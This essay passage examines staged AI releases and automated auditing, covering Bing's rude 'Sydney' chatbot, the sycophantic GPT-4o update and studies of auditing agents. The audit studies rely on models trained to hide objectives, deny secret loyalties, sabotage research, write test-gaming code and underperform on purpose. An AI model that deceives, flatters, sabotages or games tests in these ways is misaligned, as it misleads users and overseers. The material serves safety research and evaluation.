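Users had complained at least ten weeks before the preview. *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) links to a thread on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user in India described rude replies. *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the chatbot told one person she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative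 who answered did not understand the complaint and asked whether it concerned Bing.

Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of web services, said in February that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Matsakis, Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. But Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting the chatbot to fix disturbing replies dating back to November. Microsoft's statement to Bloomberg said that earlier trials had helped inform the preview, but did not mention the complaints. Some engineers may have known about the rudeness and underestimated it, and Parakhin may not have heard of it.

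Most of the conversations in the year of trials may also have revealed little about the model that people used in February, because the model had changed. OpenAI gave Microsoft a much stronger model in the summer of 2022. Warren reports in *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years* that, according to people familiar with the work, the chatbot had far less personality until late that year.

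Warren's sources also said that Microsoft brought the announcement forward by a couple of weeks to compete with Google. Keeping the original date would probably not have helped much if the responsible team had already overlooked the complaints for ten weeks. More early users might have produced enough complaints to get noticed, but Microsoft could have achieved the same by telling its support staff about the trial and giving them a way to pass reports to the engineers.

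### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognize the problem, and about two more to correct it fully. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure could affect a very large group.

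OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update. The update's scores on prepared tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared users' reactions to the old and new versions, the small number of users who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose to trust the users' reactions over the experts' unease. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but had no test for it in the release process.

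The update had thus already gone through a small first stage, the A/B test, which gave a misleading result. Testing with more users would have made OpenAI more confident in that result without correcting it, because people often prefer an agreeable answer. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating.

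The flattery was noticeable enough for staff to recognise the problem within days, so the arithmetic of rare failures doesn't explain this case either. A few people deliberately looking for it might have found it before release. "Slightly off" was too vague to test, but with a few more days to work out what bothered them, the testers might have made a specific guess, such as that the model praised bad plans. That is speculation, although the guess would have been an easy one for a company already worried about sycophancy. Extra time would have been most useful here if a tester's doubt could have triggered it.

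OpenAI promised afterwards to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also planned, in some cases, to let users opt in to an early testing phase and give feedback. The company had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle. Announcing updates could speed up discovery, since people who know a model has changed are more likely to connect a strange answer with the change and report it.

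### What GPT-2's nine months found

OpenAI first tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model it published in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), came out in February. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals gave OpenAI time to study risks and benefits as model size increased.

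Unlike a release to 1% of users, these stages let anybody download each version once it was out, and the model got larger from stage to stage. The public could not discover a failure found only in the largest version until the last stage, so OpenAI let four research organisations study that version before its release.

OpenAI listed the results in November. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, and the average rating was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next size and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's program for detecting text from the largest version caught about 95% of it, which the company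 considered too low for the program to be used alone. OpenAI also examined some of the model's biases and concluded that the field needed standards for studying them.

OpenAI also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". We cannot use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the rate of misuse from this finding, because OpenAI did not know how many people had tried to misuse the model or how many successful attempts it would have noticed. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

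All of this was useful, but it mostly answered questions people were already asking about disinformation, terrorism, bias and detection. GPT-2 very probably had the reversal curse too, since it learned in the same way as GPT-3. During the nine-month staged release, anybody could have tested the public versions for it, and four outside groups were studying the largest version. But nobody thought to look for it, and researchers did not describe it until 2023.

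OpenAI also had less to gain by waiting because other developers were building similar models. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. By November, others had released larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

The limited releases of 2026 had another purpose, which was to give defenders access first. The developers feared that attackers could use the models to break into computer systems.

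In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations. *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. According to The Hacker News (2026), 6,202 of these were suspected flaws in open-source projects, and later analysis had confirmed 1,726 of them. Some of the rest may also be real, because checking flaws had become slower than finding them.

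This stage uncovered many vulnerabilities, but they were in other people's software, not in Mythos itself, so their number doesn't show how many of the model's own failures the partners noticed. The partners also used the model mainly to examine code. Fifty companies doing that for two months could easily miss a failure that appears when somebody asks for medical advice.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented in the original group. It also says that Anthropic did not yet have the safeguards needed to release such abilities to everyone, and knew of no other developer that did.

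Only a week later, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic built the Fable models with safeguards that block or limit their performance in risky areas. *Behold Mythos!* lists safety classifiers only for Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to selected partners. So the main change before the wider release was in the protection against misuse. Anthropic kept this division in later versions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2.

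OpenAI moved faster with GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios, the first organisations to receive it belonged to the company's Daybreak Access programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the early start was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities. OpenAI promised the model to paying customers within days, so it had announced the next stage before the first organisations could have reported much. With GPT-2, by contrast, it had said in August 2019 that partners' findings or malicious use might change its plan to release the largest version. A stage of a few days can give defenders a small head start and reveal common faults, but in the earlier example even ten days with 1% of use were barely enough to recognise a one-in-a-million failure.

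Customers can add their own stages by using OpenAI's controls to restrict Astra to approved websites and applications at first, then widening its access later. In a company test of mistakes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, Astra caused unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But if customers gave Astra about nine times as many tasks, the total number of such outcomes would be roughly the same. Starting cautiously lets customers notice some of them while Astra can reach only a few systems.

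### Recall, consent and the choice of early users

Starting with a small release limits the number of failures only if the developer can stop the release when a problem is found. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. After Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to both, and the company later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people delete the old one, so cases may continue for years after the failure is recognised.

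Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*. If a failure had taken ten days to recognise, Stability AI would have had two days to correct it before the leak.

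People who use a model for work or advice have not necessarily agreed to help test it. Those who joined the Bing preview knew they were trying something new, while GPT-4o's users received an update that OpenAI had not announced. Asking for volunteers is fairer, but volunteers are often more interested in the technology than other users and perhaps quicker to forgive its mistakes. A random sample gives a better picture of how the public will use a model, though it includes people who would have preferred to wait.

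Choosing early users by invitation can leave out whole groups. Suppose a failure affects only people in one profession, who make up one in 10,000 of a model's 100 million users. A random 1% of users would include about 100 of them, but 50 software companies might include none. Giving those companies another month with the model would do little to reveal the failure, but adding a few people from that profession might reveal it within days. Anthropic's second group, which included hospitals and water systems, probably widened the range of uses more than another 150 software companies would have.

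*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes letting a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that early users cover a wider range of uses. Testers could also publish unflattering results with less fear of losing access. But the board would have fewer testers to choose from if the model were dangerous. Each new Glasswing partner, for example, has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access, which a bank can probably do more easily than a small clinic or an individual researcher with an unusual question.

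## Whether AI testers add independent hypotheses

A developer can also add testers without admitting outsiders, by using an AI system that investigates other models. The system can run on the developer's own computers, and if one copy works, the developer can start a thousand the same day, provided it has enough chips. The number of investigators then no longer depends on hiring or vetting.

A thousand copies of an AI tester share the same training, and usually the same instructions, so they are less independent than a thousand strangers would be. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so two copies with the same task may still start with different guesses. The benefit of using many copies depends on how much those guesses vary.

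### What pooling many investigations did

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an investigator agent that could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. Anthropic tested the agent on an auditing game in which a model hides a planted objective. Three of four human teams had won the same game. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to stick to an early hypothesis. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

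Copies with the same knowledge can still produce a gain of this kind. Boyer (2025) writes in reading-group notes, also titled *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that the combining agent started from ten reports. If each run independently has a 13% chance of naming the objective, all ten miss it with probability 0.87^10, or about 25%, so at least one report should name it about 75% of the time.

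The combining agent did much worse than that. Its 42% is about what four independent runs would achieve if someone always recognised the right answer among them. If Boyer's figure is correct, the combining agent's input probably included the right answer in many of the cases it failed.

Restarting also helps when an agent fixates on a wrong guess. A few more hours do little to help that copy, while a new copy may start with a better guess. Ten short runs can therefore do better than one run ten times as long, for the same reason that ten people could in the earlier arithmetic. But each restart draws from the guesses this model tends to make, so no number of restarts will produce a guess it never makes.

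The 13% and 42% may also overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic used this game to develop them as well as to test them. Anthropic also found that searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to winning, so copies that can only chat with a model may do worse.

### When every copy misses

A larger benchmark shows more clearly what copies of the same agent all miss. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty, and to deny it when asked. An investigator agent then examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

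Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in about 37% of runs. It readily found behaviours that appear in nearly every answer, such as flattery, but in 16 runs it never identified one model's opposition to AI regulation, which appears only in discussions of policy. If the chance of success had been 37% in each run, all 16 would have failed less than once in a thousand times, so the runs shared a blind spot. Repeating the run did not help, but a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity raised the agent's success rate on the same model from 0% to 88% (14 of 16 runs).

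After sixteen misses, the success rate could still be as high as 17% per run, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of a hundred copies would almost certainly succeed. AI testers may differ in this respect from the people in the earlier example, nine out of ten of whom could never form the right hypothesis. A model may form it only once in a thousand runs, but a developer can run it a thousand times.

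Anthropic's agents also seem to share blind spots. According to Boyer, two agents built for different jobs both failed to detect the same two behaviours: writing code that only satisfies particular tests, and deliberately doing poor research. Those behaviours may just be hard to detect, but even then, an agent built on a similar model is unlikely to suggest a hypothesis the others missed.

Safety training can create another gap that copies of a model share. *ANCHOR* (2026) presents an automated auditing system designed to play a malicious user, because existing auditors either refuse that role or play it badly, which makes the models they test look safer than they are. If one copy refuses to try something because of its training, most of the others probably will too.

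### More machines and the same bugs

Software testers faced this problem earlier with fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of partly random inputs to other software until it fails. Böhme and Falk recorded more than four years of processor time spent fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs. They calculated that if one machine finds a set of vulnerabilities in five hours and 40 minutes, 512 machines would find the same ones in under a minute.

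Finding new bugs took far more machines. In one illustration, a company that has stopped finding bugs multiplies its machines by 100 and finds five more. An attacker who then uses 100 times as many machines as the company finds at most five more.

Böhme and Falk calculated the times for 512 machines rather than running that many. They divided the recorded times by the number of machines, assuming that the machines would share everything without overhead. Their mathematical model makes the same simplification, so doubling the number of machines produces as many inputs as doubling the time.

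Identical AI testers fit this description. If every copy has the same discovery rate, a thousand copies find as many failures in a day as one copy finds in a thousand days. In the earlier system with 23 failures in every tenfold range of rates, a thousand copies find about 69 more failures in a day than one copy. Finding another 69 in a day would take a million copies.

Copies of an AI tester are still valuable when only three days remain before a release. They can fit thousands of investigator-days into that time, unless the number of answers is capped or a test takes two weeks to run. But they don't provide the extra benefit of using people with different discovery rates.

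The curve isn't always smooth. In tests of a library for reading structured documents, Böhme and Falk saw a sudden increase in the code the fuzzer reached, and continued the run for three months to investigate. With a network analysis tool, 64 machines reached no more code than eight. A long period without discoveries is therefore weak evidence that nothing is left to find.

### How alike the ideas of language models are

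Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can propose hypotheses. It is harder to measure whether many models, or many runs of one model, would propose different hypotheses, and most of the evidence comes from creative writing. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed only two main groups. Time was a river in one and a weaver in the other.

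*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) finds that the convergence is real but that the original study described it incorrectly. The paper sorted 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models by what each compared time to. The river appeared in 90.2% of answers, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. A long tail of rarer comparisons brought the total to 144. In a newer set of 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the river appeared in 80.5% of answers.

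They also questioned how Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity. A program gave each pair of answers a score that approaches 1 as their meanings converge, and 61% of pairs answering the same question scored above 0.8. Answers to unrelated questions almost never score that high, but answers that express different ideas about the same subject, such as a river and a thief, do so in 20% to 32% of cases, depending on how one sorts the ideas. The 61% figure is therefore two to three times the rate for different ideas about one subject, a much smaller gap than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

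Nobody knows yet whether people would do better. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so a crowd might also repeat it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Different models give overlapping answers, but they are not interchangeable. For each question, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models. The number would be one if different models never gave similar answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model answered. Adding a second model to a test therefore probably brings in some new guesses, but fewer than an independent investigator would.

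If guesses about failures follow the same pattern as metaphors, most copies will start with the same few suspicions, and unusual suspicions will appear only over many runs. Producing metaphors is only loosely similar to testing, though. A tester also reacts to what the model under test does, which may lead two copies to different suspicions or to the same obvious oddity.

### What widens the search

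Asking for many ideas at once may help more than asking many times for one. One of the 43 models answered with long lists of metaphors. Its 50 answers were 2% of the total, but removing them reduces the number of different metaphors from 144 to 78. A developer could ask each copy for its 30 least obvious hypotheses before it starts testing, but someone would then have to decide which are worth testing.

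Rewording a request made models repeat their most common idea less often, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas they produced. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

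A model can vary its strategies without finding different weaknesses. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) had four older models attack a deliberately weak test server 100 times each. The three that ran at the same randomness setting used 98, 69 and 48 distinct strategies. The most varied model completed the whole task in 56 of its 100 runs, and the least varied in 85. All the strategies led to the same three weaknesses, which Erdem had installed. Two models usually attacked one service first, while the other two started elsewhere. This difference in starting points is a modest argument for mixing models, especially if agents tend to stick with their first idea.

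There is better evidence for tools that supply ideas from outside the agent. The most successful ones in AuditBench used a second model to write a diverse set of prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results, which raised the success rate from 37% to over 50%. One hidden behaviour was to praise only the work of Anthropic's researchers. The agent usually missed this because it had no reason to claim to work there. One of these tools had the model being tested write messages from imaginary users, and some of those users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. This hint came from the tested model's own training, and extra copies of the agent talking to it in the ordinary way probably would not have revealed it, however many there were.

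A tester can also use each result to guide the next test. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model writes a test, the model being tested responds and a third model judges the response. The system first covers a list of risk categories. It then returns more often to categories that have produced failures, while still sampling uncertain ones, and varies the setting and format to avoid repeating one test in different words. It found more failures than a fixed set of prompts did, for every model with results for both.

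Automated testers seem to need some control on repetition. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that without one, an automated search ended up trying variations on a single template. With one, the search found 47 confirmed failures in an open OpenAI model, compared with 12 for human experts who sent the same number of prompts. The two were matched on prompts, not hours, and human experts may do their best work when they think for a long time between prompts.

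Both systems search within categories that people chose beforehand. Zhang and colleagues' system can find that a model is much weaker in one category than anyone expected, then test that weakness in situations nobody wrote down. It cannot add categories, so failures outside the existing ones get little attention.

### Guessing, testing and noticing

Finding an overlooked failure involves forming a hypothesis, running tests and recognising that a result matters. The case for automation is strongest for running tests. When a person describes a behaviour, Anthropic's evaluation agent designs, writes and runs a test for it, and in 88% of runs the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The failures were mostly in a few subtle or rare behaviours. The investigator agents, which had to guess the behaviour themselves, succeeded 13% of the time in one setting and 37%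 in another. The gap between the evaluation and investigator agents is large, although their tasks were not equally hard.

AI testers are much less reliable at recognising an important result. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. Petri, an automated auditor that invents situations for a model and plays the other roles in them, produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

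In its notes on single conversations, Petri almost always flagged the sabotage, but the signal disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed unrelated odd behaviour. Bowman then read some of the highest-scoring conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. Running more copies of Petri would have produced more conversations but left the averages about the same. The harmless models in this experiment were unusually erratic, and Treutlein and colleagues think Petri would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the better-behaved model that Anthropic sells.

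Sheshadri and colleagues saw similar lapses. Some tools revealed the hidden behaviour when a separate model checked their output, but the agent using them still gave the wrong answer. It often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and dismissed it as an unimportant quirk. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also found their AI analysts too ready to believe the rogue agents' explanations.

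Using several AI judges solves only part of this problem. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, different models largely agreed on whether a response was a failure, but agreed less on why it failed and how serious the failure was. The disagreement about seriousness matters because that judgement often decides whether anybody looks further. Even when judges agree, their agreement is weak reassurance if they share a blind spot. Models that wrote good tests were also not always good judges.

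Planted behaviours are a limited test of whether agents can form new hypotheses, because researchers can only plant behaviours they have already imagined. Success shows that an agent can guess something it was not told, but not that it can guess something nobody has thought of. The best evidence that agents can go further comes from real models. While testing Claude 4, Anthropic's red-teaming agent brought to light an unplanted behaviour that the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations drift into joyful spiritual language.

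That agent holds hundreds of varied conversations, and a person must review the ones that look worrying. It found seven out of ten planted behaviours in experiments. Boyer reports that in those experiments it tried each of 255 starting instructions twice, and a filter kept the 60 most concerning conversations. At five minutes each, one person can read those in five hours. If a developer ran a thousand times as many conversations and kept the same share, the reading would take 5,000 hours.
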